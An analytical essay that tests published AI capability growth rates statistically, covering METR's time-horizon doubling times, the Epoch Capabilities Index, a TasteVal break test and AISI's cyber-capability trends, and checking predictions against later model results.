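Here t is the task's length, h is the model's time horizon, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the probability of success is one half. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, had a horizon of 59 minutes and an 80% success rate on tasks of about 15 minutes, which implies a β close to 1. With β = 1, the odds of success are h/t, so the model should complete about a third of two-hour tasks and a fifth of four-hour tasks.

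To get a confidence interval, the researchers resampled the task families (groups of similar tasks), then the tasks within each family, then the attempts at each task, and refitted the curve each time. They then plotted the logarithm of each model's horizon against its release date and fitted a straight line. For 11 leading models from GPT-2 in 2019 to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the horizon's doubling time was 212 days, with a 95% interval of 171 to 249.

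The team had already tested this trend once, by checking it against older models. Its exploratory work covered only models from 2023 onwards and gave a doubling time of about six months. The team then wrote 66 very short tasks so that it could measure models as weak as GPT-2, and checked whether the recent trend matched the longer one. The recent trend had a doubling time of 191 days, close to the 212 days for the whole period.

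Kwa and colleagues estimated a shorter doubling time of 104 days from 2024 models, but they had much less confidence in this recent trend because it was based on six models. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) rounded the shorter doubling time to four months in July 2025. Both the seven-month and four-month figures had therefore been published before OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025.

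### GPT-5 against both rates

GPT-5 came out 164 days after Claude 3.7 Sonnet. In January 2026, METR published revised horizons of 60 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet (interval 32 to 106) and 214 minutes for GPT-5 (117 to 480). The seven-month rate predicts

60 × 2^(164/212) ≈ 103 minutes

and the four-month rate predicts about 153. GPT-5's interval excludes the first and contains the second, which looks like a clear verdict for the faster rate.

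But the starting point is uncertain too. On a base-2 logarithmic scale, GPT-5's interval implies a standard error of about 0.52 doublings, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet's implies about 0.44. If the two errors are independent, the difference between the models has a standard error of √(0.52² + 0.44²) = 0.68 doublings. The prediction intervals in the table use this figure.

| Assumed growth | Predicted horizon | Prediction treated as exact | Prediction interval | Allowing for both errors |
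|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60 minutes | Excluded: z = 3.5 | 24 to 151 minutes | Excluded: z = 2.7, p = 0.007 |
| Doubling every 7 months | 103 minutes | Excluded: z = 2.0 | 41 to 259 minutes | Contained: z = 1.6, p = 0.12 |
| Doubling every 4 months | 153 minutes | Contained: z = 0.9 | 60 to 385 minutes | Contained: z = 0.7, p = 0.47 |

With both errors included, GPT-5's time horizon is consistent with a doubling time of either four or seven months, but not with zero growth. The likelihood ratio favours four months over seven by less than 3 to 1.

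The result also depends on the choice of tasks. On METR's original tasks, Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a horizon of 56 minutes and GPT-5 had one of 138 minutes, with an interval of 68 to 281. The prediction for GPT-5 would then be 96 minutes with a seven-month doubling time and 142 minutes with a four-month one. GPT-5's horizon is very close to the four-month prediction, but its interval also contains the seven-month prediction, even if we ignore that prediction's uncertainty.

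Starting from one model is also risky because that model may lie above or below the trend. According to Kwa and colleagues, Claude 3.7 Sonnet lay above the long-run line, so a seven-month extrapolation from it gives higher predictions than the line itself. METR's publications give the slopes of its lines but not their heights, so a substitute line has to be fitted to the individual horizons in the paper. A straight line through the six horizons for models from 2024 and early 2025 has a doubling time of 112 days, near METR's own 104, and predicts 174 minutes for GPT-5. Based on the scatter around the line, the prediction interval is 81 to 375 minutes, and the measured 138 minutes is well within it.

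A line that passes through the middle of the same six points but doubles only every 212 days predicts 64 minutes for GPT-5, just below the model's interval on the original tasks. The seven-month rate therefore fits GPT-5 less well when projected from this line than when projected from Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The evidence against that rate is still modest, because the line rests on six points and its prediction falls only just outside the interval.

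### Claude Mythos Preview at the edge of the scale

Predictions based on different doubling times diverge more as the gap between models grows. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview appeared in early April 2026, about 405 days after Claude 3.7 Sonnet. METR estimated its time horizon at 16 hours or more, with an interval of 8.5 to 55 hours. By then METR had published doubling times of 196, 131 and 89 days, for trends starting in 2019, 2023 and 2024.

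| Doubling time | Predicted from Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Prediction interval | Predicted from Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 196 days | 4.2 hours | 1.4 to 13 hours | 15 hours |
| 131 days | 8.5 hours | 2.8 to 26 hours | 16.5 hours |
| 89 days | 23 hours | 7.7 to 71 hours | 19 hours |

The prediction intervals again combine the errors of the two measurements. Sixteen hours lies inside the intervals for doubling times of 131 and 89 days, so the Mythos result can't be used to choose between them. It lies outside the interval for 196 days (z = 2.4, p = 0.02), so the long-run rate was too slow, at least from this starting point.

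METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the page where the organisation posts new results, warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the current tasks. A horizon of "at least 16 hours" can contradict a prediction of 4 hours but not one of 23 or 100 hours, so it could not have rejected a fast rate.

The comparison also mixes two versions of the method. On 3 March 2026, METR corrected a curve-fitting mistake, which lowered the horizons of recent models by up to 20%. The 60-minute estimate for Claude 3.7 Sonnet predates the correction, and the Mythos result follows it. According to METR (2026), estimates for models in the middle of the range changed less than those for models at the top. Even if the corrected starting value were 20% higher, z for the 196-day rate would be 2.05, still just over the cut-off.

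Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, could serve as a starting value, since its figure of 11 hours 59 minutes is from the same side of the correction as the one for Mythos. But Mythos came only two months later, so the three rates give similar predictions, from 15 to 19 hours, and all of them fit. The consistent figures available therefore cover too short a period to tell the rates apart.

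### The slope since 2023

A slope fitted to all the models should be more precise than a comparison of two. In its January 2026 revision, METR enlarged the set of tasks from 170 to 228 and re-estimated the time horizons of 14 models. It then refitted the trend from three starting dates. The table gives the doubling times in days, with 95% intervals where METR reported them.

| Models since | Original tasks | Revised tasks |
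|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 195.8 (162 to 223) | 196.5 |
| 2023 | 165.3 (129 to 211) | 130.8 (107 to 161) |
| 2024 | 108.9 | 88.6 |

On the revised tasks, the confidence interval for the doubling time since 2023 is 107 to 161 days, which excludes seven months and includes four. The estimated slope is 2.79 doublings a year, with a standard error of about 0.29, compared with a prediction of 1.72 from the March 2025 paper. The difference gives z = 3.7 if the prediction is exact, and z = 3.2 (p = 0.002) after including the prediction's standard error of 0.17. This is much stronger evidence against the prediction than either GPT-5 or Mythos provides.

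On the original tasks, the result for the same period is borderline. The interval for the doubling time ends at 211 days, one day short of the paper's 212. When the prediction's error is included, z is 1.5 and the difference is not significant. The result became a firm rejection with a new set of tasks and a slightly different list of models.

METR attributes the change to older models scoring lower and recent ones higher. The horizons of two GPT-4 versions fell by 35% and 57%, while GPT-5's rose by 55% and Claude Opus 4.5's by 11%. METR thinks the new tasks probably come from a slightly different distribution of difficulty, because it had no rigid rule for selecting them. It considers the new set better overall, and there is no sign that it picked tasks to produce a faster trend. However, the strongest evidence against the seven-month prediction comes from the new tasks rather than the ones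 used to make the prediction.

The choice of starting date is also a problem, because each later start gives a shorter doubling time. There is a practical reason to start in 2023, since METR did not re-estimate any older models. The 2024 start is easier to defend as fixed in advance, because the March 2025 paper had already singled out that year, but METR gave no interval for the resulting doubling time of 89 days. Kwa and colleagues recommended formally testing for a change of slope if the faster growth continued.

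The since-2023 trend overlaps with the data behind the seven-month estimate, since eight of that estimate's 11 models date from 2023 or later. The fast growth of 2024 had also prompted the question, so a trend that includes it is not an independent test.

A cleaner comparison uses only growth after the paper's last model. Between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5, released nine months later, the horizon on the revised tasks rose from 60 to 320 minutes, a doubling time of 113 days. The original tasks give 115 days, so this result does not depend on the revision. However, it is much less precise. Treating the two models' errors as independent gives an interval of 72 to 259 days, which includes both four and seven months.

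### Errors that the models share

The assumption of independent errors is probably too pessimistic. Every model attempts much the same tasks, and some tasks are unusually easy or hard for their length. If the sample contains too many tasks that are easy for their length, all the models look better than they should. Kwa and colleagues say the errors are highly correlated between models, so they are more confident in the slope than in any single horizon.

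An error that raises two horizons by the same factor cancels out of their ratio. The standard error of the difference then becomes smaller, by the same formula that applies when a new estimate reuses old data. Suppose the correlation between two models' errors is 0.5:

- For GPT-5, z against the seven-month prediction rises from 1.6 to 2.2, which rejects it. Any correlation above about 0.4 would be enough.
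- For growth from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Claude Opus 4.5, the interval for the doubling time narrows from 72–259 days to 81–189, which also excludes seven months.

So the finding that GPT-5 excludes neither rate depends on an assumption that METR's own researchers doubt. The actual correlation between errors is hard to guess. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's horizon depends heavily on tasks of about an hour, and Claude Opus 4.5's on tasks of several hours, so the two share only part of their error. An analyst could measure the correlation from METR's published data by redrawing the same tasks for both models and recording how the ratio of their horizons varies.

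Even if the ratio were measured perfectly, individual models would still lie above or below any trend because of how their developers trained them and when they released them. METR calculates its intervals for the slope by resampling task families, tasks and attempts. This shows how the slope would change with different tasks, but because METR doesn't resample models, the intervals don't include how it would change if a few other models had been at the frontier.

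Shared errors also weaken a common complaint about the chart. The blog post *You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* objects that the intervals for GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet overlap substantially, although Sonnet was obviously better. Checking for overlap is too strict a test of whether two independent estimates differ, and it is even stricter when the estimates are correlated. The post is right, though, that the chart shows a trend over several years much better than one over a few months.

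### Few long tasks

Errors that affect only the recent models do not cancel. Estimating a horizon of several hours requires long tasks, which are scarce and hard to time. The January revision raised the number of tasks of eight hours or more from 14 to 31, but only five of those 31 have lengths based on people completing them. *How to game the METR plot*, a post from December 2025, pointed out that only 14 of the original tasks were between one and four hours long, the range in which the leading models improved that year.

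In a March 2026 review of its own method, METR estimated how noisy its task lengths are. About 80% of individual human attempts fall within a factor of three of a task's true length, and 80% of researchers' estimates fall within a factor of four. The longest tasks on the list are probably there partly because someone overestimated their lengths, so the horizons of the strongest models are probably too high. To judge the size of this bias, METR added extra noise to the lengths, observed how the horizons changed, and extrapolated back to zero noise. This lowered Claude Opus 4.6's horizon from about 12 hours to 7 hours 38 minutes, though METR stresses that the correction is very uncertain.

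A handful of tasks can have a similar effect. Leaving out the publicly available tasks reduces Claude Opus 4.6's horizon by 40%, to 7 hours 11 minutes. Nearly all the difference comes from a small group of machine-learning research problems on which the model did far better than its predecessor. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on these problems, and METR thinks the high scores are genuine.

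The slope of the fitted curve also affects the horizon. Strong models occasionally fail tasks that take a person only minutes or seconds. A steep logistic curve gives such failures almost no probability, so they make the fitted curve shallower. With few very long tasks to constrain it, a shallower curve crosses 50% at a longer task length. When METR changed Claude Opus 4.6's results so that it passed every task under 15 minutes, its horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though its record was strictly better. The mistake that METR corrected in March had a similar effect, because a penalty made every curve slightly too shallow.

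To indicate how far these problems could account for the faster trend, the table gives the average doubling time from GPT-4 to Claude Opus 4.6 under METR's alternative analyses. All the calculations use the same horizon for GPT-4, from March 2023, of about 4 minutes.

| Treatment of Claude Opus 4.6 | Horizon | Doubling time since GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Standard analysis after the correction | 11 h 59 min | 141 days |
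| Every task under 15 minutes counted as a success | about 9 h | 150 days |
| Adjusted for noise in task lengths | 7 h 38 min | 155 days |
| Private tasks only | 7 h 11 min | 157 days |
| Lowest of METR's noise-adjusted results, private tasks only | 5 h 9 min | 169 days |

For the average doubling time to be seven months, Claude Opus 4.6's horizon would have to be about 2 hours 8 minutes, less than half the lowest figure in the table. GPT-4's horizon is also uncertain, but even at the upper end of its January interval, 6.9 minutes, the lowest figure for Claude Opus 4.6 gives a doubling time of 193 days, still under seven months. The scarcity of long tasks makes the pace hard to measure and probably exaggerates it, but the problem would have to be considerably worse for the doubling time to be seven months.

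### More than one curve fits

All these tests assume that growth is exponential. Jonas Moss questions this in *METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories* (2026), a reanalysis that estimates the difficulty of every task and the ability of every model together. Moss tried four curves for ability over time: a straight line (which means exponential growth in the horizon), a quadratic, a power law and an S-curve that levels off. All four fitted the revised data about equally well.

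The straight line gives a doubling time of 4.3 months, with a 95% interval of 3.7 to 5.1, which agrees with METR's recent trend and excludes seven months. Under the other curves the doubling time keeps changing, so there is no single value to test. The choice of curve has little effect on estimates for the past but a large effect on forecasts. The average forecast date for a one-month horizon is September 2028 with the straight line and November 2027 with the quadratic, while the S-curve rarely reaches that horizon.

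A METR researcher replied that the data go back to 2019, and that the earlier models would probably favour the straight line or something close to it. Moss then added those models and still found little difference in fit. The data also had a visible kink that no single smooth curve fitted well. METR also argues against an S-curve on its page, because nothing in the data yet suggests a slowdown and the early part of an S-curve looks exponential anyway. This is a fair reason not to forecast a plateau, but it is not evidence against one.

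Moss also treats the human times as exact, and says this makes the intervals too narrow. The rejection of a seven-month doubling time under the exponential model is therefore somewhat less secure than the interval suggests.

### When ten times longer is not ten times harder

A doubling time is a natural summary only if each doubling means roughly the same thing. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) found in October that this condition fails over part of METR's scale. The paper reanalysed results for 228 tasks and 26 models. METR's method assumes that a task's difficulty rises linearly with the logarithm of the time humans take to complete it. Nguyen and Fithian instead let the data determine the shape of a single curve for all the models.

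Their curve is close to straight over most of the range but nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes. A task that takes a person half an hour is on average hardly harder for an AI model than one that takes a few minutes. Raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases and look identical on METR's chart.

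The flat stretch matters most for GPT-4-era models. The new curve substantially changed the estimates for six models with horizons between 2 and 15 minutes, moving some outside METR's 95% intervals. Nguyen and Fithian checked the curve on task families left out of the fit, and it predicted success better than the straight-line version on all 12 of their measures.

The early doublings since 2023 are therefore not equivalent to the later ones. GPT-4 started at about 4 minutes, so roughly three of the seven and a half doublings up to Claude Opus 4.6 took place between 2 and 30 minutes, where difficulty barely rises. But growth did not slow down above that range. The horizon doubled about every 97 days from Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 60 minutes to Claude Opus 4.6's 12 hours, and the easier range can't explain that pace because all of this growth happened above it.

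Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute the exponential growth. They estimated each model's general ability without converting it to minutes. After rescaling, these abilities matched METR's published horizons almost perfectly (R² = 0.996), and more closely than their own improved horizons did. METR's straight-line method uses a model's results on every task, so a flat stretch in the middle has little influence on the ranking or the overall trend. The slope may be a good measure of how fast ability is rising even where the minutes on the axis are misleading. That may not hold for tasks longer than 30 hours, which might contain another flat stretch or a steep one.

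### The trend up to April 2026

METR's chart ends with Claude Mythos Preview, which METR added on 8 May 2026. The results file behind the chart contains METR's fitted doubling times, which Poleg's *The Task Horizon* reports as about 188 days for the whole series and about 129 days since 2023, with data up to April 2026. Both are slightly shorter than in January, so neither the March correction nor the newer models changed the trend much.

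Poleg gives no intervals, but if the newer estimate has the same relative uncertainty as January's, its interval runs from about 106 to 159 days and still excludes seven months. The newer estimate would share most of its models and tasks with January's, so it adds little independent evidence.

METR measures models as its capacity allows, so the chart also omits some frontier models. Its page lists Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5 among recent models without a published horizon. The length of the tasks is a more immediate limit. At 129 days per doubling, a horizon of 16 hours in early April would have reached 32 hours by mid-August 2026, longer than any task in the set. Testing whether later models keep to that pace would require longer tasks, and enough people completing them to establish how long they take.

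## Epoch's capability index and the search for a change of pace

METR's chart is running out of long tasks, and most benchmarks run out of hard questions much sooner. The Epoch Capabilities Index, which the audit of outdated AI papers used to rank models, gets around this by combining many benchmarks of different difficulty into a longer record. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* says this record might reveal changes in the pace of progress.

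### One scale for many benchmarks

The method comes from a paper by Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. They give each model a capability C, and each benchmark a difficulty D and a slope α. A model's expected score is then

score = 1 / (1 + exp[−α(C − D)])

A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. The slope determines how quickly scores rise as capability increases. Ho and colleagues looked for the values of C, D and α that best reproduced 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. The fit can compare two models that never took the same test, because the scores of other models that took both tests show how much harder one test is than the other. The fit doesn't use release dates, so it doesn't force capability to rise steadily over time.

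The scores alone do not determine the zero point or the unit of the scale, so Ho and colleagues set both by giving WinoGrande, an older test of common sense, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. On this scale GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60 and GPT-5 has 2.65, so the formula gives them 83% and 93% on WinoGrande. On an invented benchmark with a difficulty of 2.1 and a slope of 4, they would score 12% and 90%. The harder test separates the two models far better, but it would be useless for comparing models much weaker than GPT-4.

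The published index uses the same kind of scale, rescaled so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150, so one of the paper's units is about 24 index points.

### A bend in April 2024

To look for an acceleration, Ho and colleagues took the models that had set a record when they came out and fitted a line that could bend once. They estimated the date of the bend and the slopes on either side from the data. The best fit had a bend in April 2024, with a slope of 0.352 units a year before it and 0.689 after, or roughly 8 and 16 index points. The ratio of the slopes is 1.95, narrowly short of the threshold they had set, which counted an acceleration as detected if the ratio exceeded 2.

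The miss means little, because the rule compares a point estimate with a round number and the ratio has no confidence interval. An earlier slope of 0.344 instead of 0.352 would have passed. That slope is also poorly known. In a later edition of the index, GPT-4's 90% interval runs from 120.8 to 130.1, a range wider than a year of growth at the old pace. When Ho and colleagues added their sparse data from before 2023, the bend moved to mid-2024 and the ratio fell to about 1.7.

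They also tested the method on artificial data, where they knew whether the pace had changed. With moderate noise, it detected a doubling of the pace within two to three months. Raising the noise from half the baseline level to four times that level made detection take 4.1 times as long on average. But on average, the method also reported an acceleration in 38% of the datasets that had none. This false-alarm rate ranged from 14% to 54%, depending on the noise and the length of the record.

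The method raises so many false alarms that an alarm is weak evidence of a real acceleration. Even if the method caught every real acceleration, an alarm would multiply the odds that one had occurred by only 1 / 0.38, or about 2.6. Ho and colleagues recommend using the method to flag possible accelerations for further investigation.

Epoch AI's follow-up *AI capabilities progress has sped up* again puts the change in April 2024 and estimates that the pace rose by 90%. Another follow-up, *Frontier AI capabilities accelerated*, puts the rates at about 8 points a year before the change and about 15 after, and warns that scores from before 2023 are very uncertain.

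Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* fits several curves to each of four measures of capability and checks how well each curve predicts data left out of the fit. Accurate predictions are better evidence for a curve than a close fit, because a needlessly flexible curve tends to predict new data badly. Three of the measures showed strong evidence of acceleration: Epoch's capability index, METR's time horizon and a set of mathematics benchmarks. Across those three, a pair of separate straight lines predicted best. The three measures cover many of the same models, so their results are not independent.

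### Searching for a break and testing a rate

Looking for a bend in old data tests the hypothesis that the slope did not change. Rejecting that hypothesis shows that one straight line does not describe the past, without showing that the new pace will last.

An analyst can test the new rate by treating it as a predicted value and comparing it with models released later. This test works well after the search for a change of pace, because the search supplies the rate to be tested. During the search, the analyst has to allow for having picked the date that made the change look largest, and then has to fix the rate before the new scores arrive.

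The usual tool for a break is the *Chow test*, which compares one straight line through all the data with separate lines before and after a given date:

F = [(S₁ − S₂) / 2] / [S₂ / (n − 4)]

S₁ is the sum of the squared distances from the single line, S₂ is the same sum for the two lines, and n is the number of observations. Two lines need four parameters instead of two, which explains the 2 and the 4. Two lines always fit at least as well as one, so S₂ is never larger than S₁. F compares the improvement with what two extra parameters would usually bring by chance. With 17 models and a date chosen in advance, F exceeds 3.8 only 5% of the time if there is no break.

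That cut-off no longer works if the analyst calculates F at every possible date and reports the largest value. With 12 independent tests, the chance of at least one false alarm would be 46%. Tests at neighbouring dates divide the models in nearly the same way, so they are not independent, and the true chance is lower but still well above 5%. The analyst can correct for this cautiously by dividing the 5% by 12, which raises the cut-off for F to about 8.6. For a more exact correction, the analyst can simulate many series without a break, run the whole search on each, and count how often the largest F is at least as large as the one in the real data.

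### TasteVal's break in December 2025

Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) used the simulation method in *TasteVal*, a benchmark of how well AI models design experiments and interpret the results. Each model directs research on eight machine-learning problems, with up to 40 hours on one chip per problem, while a second AI model writes the code. The *compute multiplier* compares how much computing the model and the best human expert on each problem needed to reach the same score. If the expert needed 20 hours and the model needed 10, the multiplier is 2. The *performance multiplier* compares how good their final results are, regardless of how much computing they used.

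Jaffe and Sherburn tried every release date that left at least three models on each side, which gave 12 ways to divide their series of 17 frontier models. For both measures, F was largest at 11 December 2025, when OpenAI released GPT-5.2.

| Measure | Largest F | p-value if the date had been fixed in advance | p-value allowing for the search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute multiplier | 26.5 | below 0.001 | below 0.001 |
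| Performance multiplier | 7.2 | 0.008 | 0.12 |

The third column comes from the standard F distribution, and the last from Jaffe and Sherburn's 3,000 simulated series. Without allowing for the search, a second acceleration in the performance multiplier would have been reported as significant, with a p-value of 0.008. Multiplying that by the 12 divisions gives 0.09, close to the simulated 0.12. Jaffe and Sherburn therefore kept a single trend for this measure, with a doubling time of 14.6 months.

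The break in the compute multiplier easily survives the correction. The multiplier's doubling time fell from 14.0 months to 3.0. Uncertainty about the break's date also affects the interval around the new rate, so Jaffe and Sherburn drew 1,000 bootstrap samples of tasks and runs and searched for the break again in each one. The break fell at the release of GPT-5.2 in 48% of the samples, at GPT-5.4 in 20%, and mostly at other nearby releases in the rest. The resulting 95% interval for the doubling time is 1.7 to 5.0 months, compared with 2.3 to 4.8 months if the date is kept fixed. In doublings a year, the intervals are 2.4 to 7.1 and 2.5 to 5.2, so fixing the date would have made the interval over 40% narrower.

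The correction allows for the choice of date but not the choice of measure, and the same runs by the same models show a sharp acceleration in the compute multiplier but no clear one in the performance multiplier. The corrected test also doesn't show that the change was sudden. The compute multipliers lie above the single line at both ends of the period and below it in the middle, which a smooth curve would also produce. Epoch AI similarly notes that real accelerations might be more continuous than its own single-bend method assumes.

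A break in TasteVal's trend does not imply a simultaneous break in Epoch's index. Jaffe and Sherburn also plotted the compute multiplier against the index instead of the date, and the trend still broke at GPT-5.2. The multiplier doubled every 15.7 index points before that model and every 4.6 points from then on. Skill at designing experiments therefore began to grow faster even relative to general capability.

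### GPT-6 Astra against three growth rates

The later pace of Epoch's index, about 15 points a year, can serve as a predicted value. GPT-5, released on 7 August 2025, scored 150. OpenAI began rolling out GPT-6 Astra about 1.07 years later, on 3 September 2026, and Epoch scored it at 167.

Testing the prediction requires a standard error for that score. Epoch AI gives 90% intervals about 6 points wide for the best models of mid-2026, which implies a standard error of just under 2 points. The table uses an assumed standard error of 2 points for GPT-6 Astra. GPT-5 adds no error because its score is fixed by definition.

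| Assumed growth per year | Predicted score | z for the observed 167 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 150 | 8.5 |
| 8 points, the pace before April 2024 | 158.6 | 4.2 |
| 15 points, the pace since then | 166.1 | 0.5 |
| 30 points, a second doubling of the pace | 182.2 | −7.6 |

The observed pace is 15.8 points a year, with an interval of about 12 to 19. This is less than a point from the predicted 15, and it rules out zero growth, a return to the old pace and a second doubling of the pace. The 90% interval is 12.8 to 18.9, so an equivalence test would show agreement with the prediction if the margin were 4 points a year, but not if it were 3.

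This test is not completely independent, because the rate of 15 points a year came from models released up to December 2025. Starting from Gemini 3 Pro, the last record-holder in those data, avoids the overlap. It scored 153.1 in November 2025, so a rate of 15 points a year predicts a score of 164.9 for GPT-6 Astra, and a rate of 8 predicts 159.4. With the errors of both scores included, z is 0.9 against the faster rate and 3.3 against the slower one, so the conclusion is the same.

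The prediction can also be based on many models instead of one. Epoch's table lists 13 reasoning models that set records between September 2024 and June 2026, and reports that the record rose by 14 points a year. A straight line fitted to those scores predicts 165.3 for the day GPT-6 Astra appeared. The scatter of the scores around the line gives a 95% prediction interval of 162.3 to 168.3. The observed 167 lies inside it, so this test provides no evidence of a new change of pace either.

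### Records depend on timing and luck

An average pace calculated from two scores doesn't show how the pace varied between them. Growth could have slowed for half a year and then sped up, and the calculation from GPT-5 would still give 15.8 points a year. The result also depends on the end date. At the end of August 2026, the best score in Epoch's table was still Claude Fable 5's 162.5, from June. The average pace since GPT-5 was then 11.7 points a year, and GPT-6 Astra raised it to 15.8 a few days later.

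Record scores also tend to be slightly too high. If five models were equally capable and each score had an independent error of 2 points, the best of the five would on average score 2.3 points above their true level. That is almost two months of growth at the recent pace. Since a record cannot fall, the top score could also rise over time through luck, even if new models were no more capable. Luck could not plausibly produce a rise of 17 points in a year, but it could explain the difference between 14 points a year and 16.

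A more recent estimate shows how much the choice of final model can matter. According to the website Globaia, METR estimated in an assessment published on 5 November 2026 that progress at Anthropic had about doubled. METR used Anthropic's version of the index but got a higher figure than Anthropic did, mainly because METR included newer, unreleased models. Outsiders can't repeat that calculation, and METR acknowledged that the public had to rely on its judgement much more than would be ideal.

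### Scores that change after publication

Epoch estimates all the scores together, so a new result can change the score of a model that nobody has retested. In the edition that ends in December 2025, Gemini 3 Pro scored 154.0 and GPT-5.2 scored 152.0. In the later edition they scored 153.1 and 153.3, which reversed their order. The newest models' scores are especially likely to change in this way because few other models do well on the hardest benchmarks. Ho and colleagues think their method probably overestimates the difficulty of those benchmarks for the same reason. If a future edition lowered GPT-6 Astra's score by 2 points, the average pace of improvement since GPT-5 would fall from 15.8 to 14.0 points a year.

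Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 keep the same scores, 20 points apart, in every edition. They came out 413 days apart, so the index always rises by 17.7 points a year between them. If new data suggested that the two models were closer than Epoch had thought, their gap would stay at 20 points and the gaps between other models would widen instead. An analyst should therefore take both endpoints from one edition and recalculate the predicted rate from that edition too. Jaffe and Sherburn rejected this kind of scale for TasteVal partly because it revises old scores. They measure models against fixed references, so past results stay the same.

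A more basic objection to reading the slope as the speed of progress is that equal steps on the index may not represent equal gains. The forum post *General capability* compares the index to IQ, where the step from 85 to 100 is not the same gain in intelligence as the step from 115 to 130. A bend in the index could therefore come partly from the scale. Epoch found a similar acceleration in METR's time horizon, which uses a different unit, so the scale is less likely to be the whole explanation.

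The index might also rise faster because developers have become better at preparing models for well-known tests. Ho and colleagues compared benchmarks for which leading AI companies had published results with benchmarks for which they had not. Estimated capabilities were 0.12 units higher on the published ones, equivalent to about 3 index points, but random divisions of the benchmarks often produced gaps as large (average p = 0.22). The comparison does not rule out an effect equal to a few months of progress.

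### Two cyber results above the trend

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, has had to decide how soon to announce a change of pace. It measures the length of the hacking tasks that models can complete on their own. According to *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, AISI estimated in November 2025 that this length was doubling every 8 months. In February 2026 it revised the doubling time to 4.7 months for the period since late 2024. Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then performed well above both trends, and AISI said it was unclear whether they marked the start of a faster one.

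AISI had estimated both rates before it reported on the two models, so the models' results count against both rates as predictions. The results are of very little use for estimating the new rate, because the models appeared only about two weeks apart, in April 2026. If each result had a standard error of half a doubling, a slope calculated from the two would have a standard error of about 16 doublings a year, whereas a doubling time of 4.7 months is only 2.6 doublings a year.

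The results could reflect faster growth, or a one-off jump followed by growth at the old pace. The two models probably share some of their error, as METR's do, so they are weaker evidence than two independent surprises.

Other tests confirm that the models were strong, but they don't establish the growth rate. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports that Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete both of AISI's simulated attacks on whole networks. It finished a 32-step attack on a company in 6 of 10 attempts and a 7-step attack on an industrial control system in 3 of 10. GPT-5.5 finished the 32-step attack in 3 of 10. These success rates on two exercises cannot be converted into a doubling time.

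AISI could use later models to distinguish a jump from a new trend if it fixed the competing predictions first. Suppose one prediction is a jump followed by doubling every 4.7 months, and the other is a new trend with a doubling time of 3 months. Six months after the jump, the two predictions would differ by only 0.7 doublings. If the comparison had a standard error of half a doubling, a test on one model would usually miss that gap. After a year the gap would be 1.4 doublings, and the same test would reject the wrong prediction about 80% of the time. Testing several models with independent errors could distinguish the predictions sooner.
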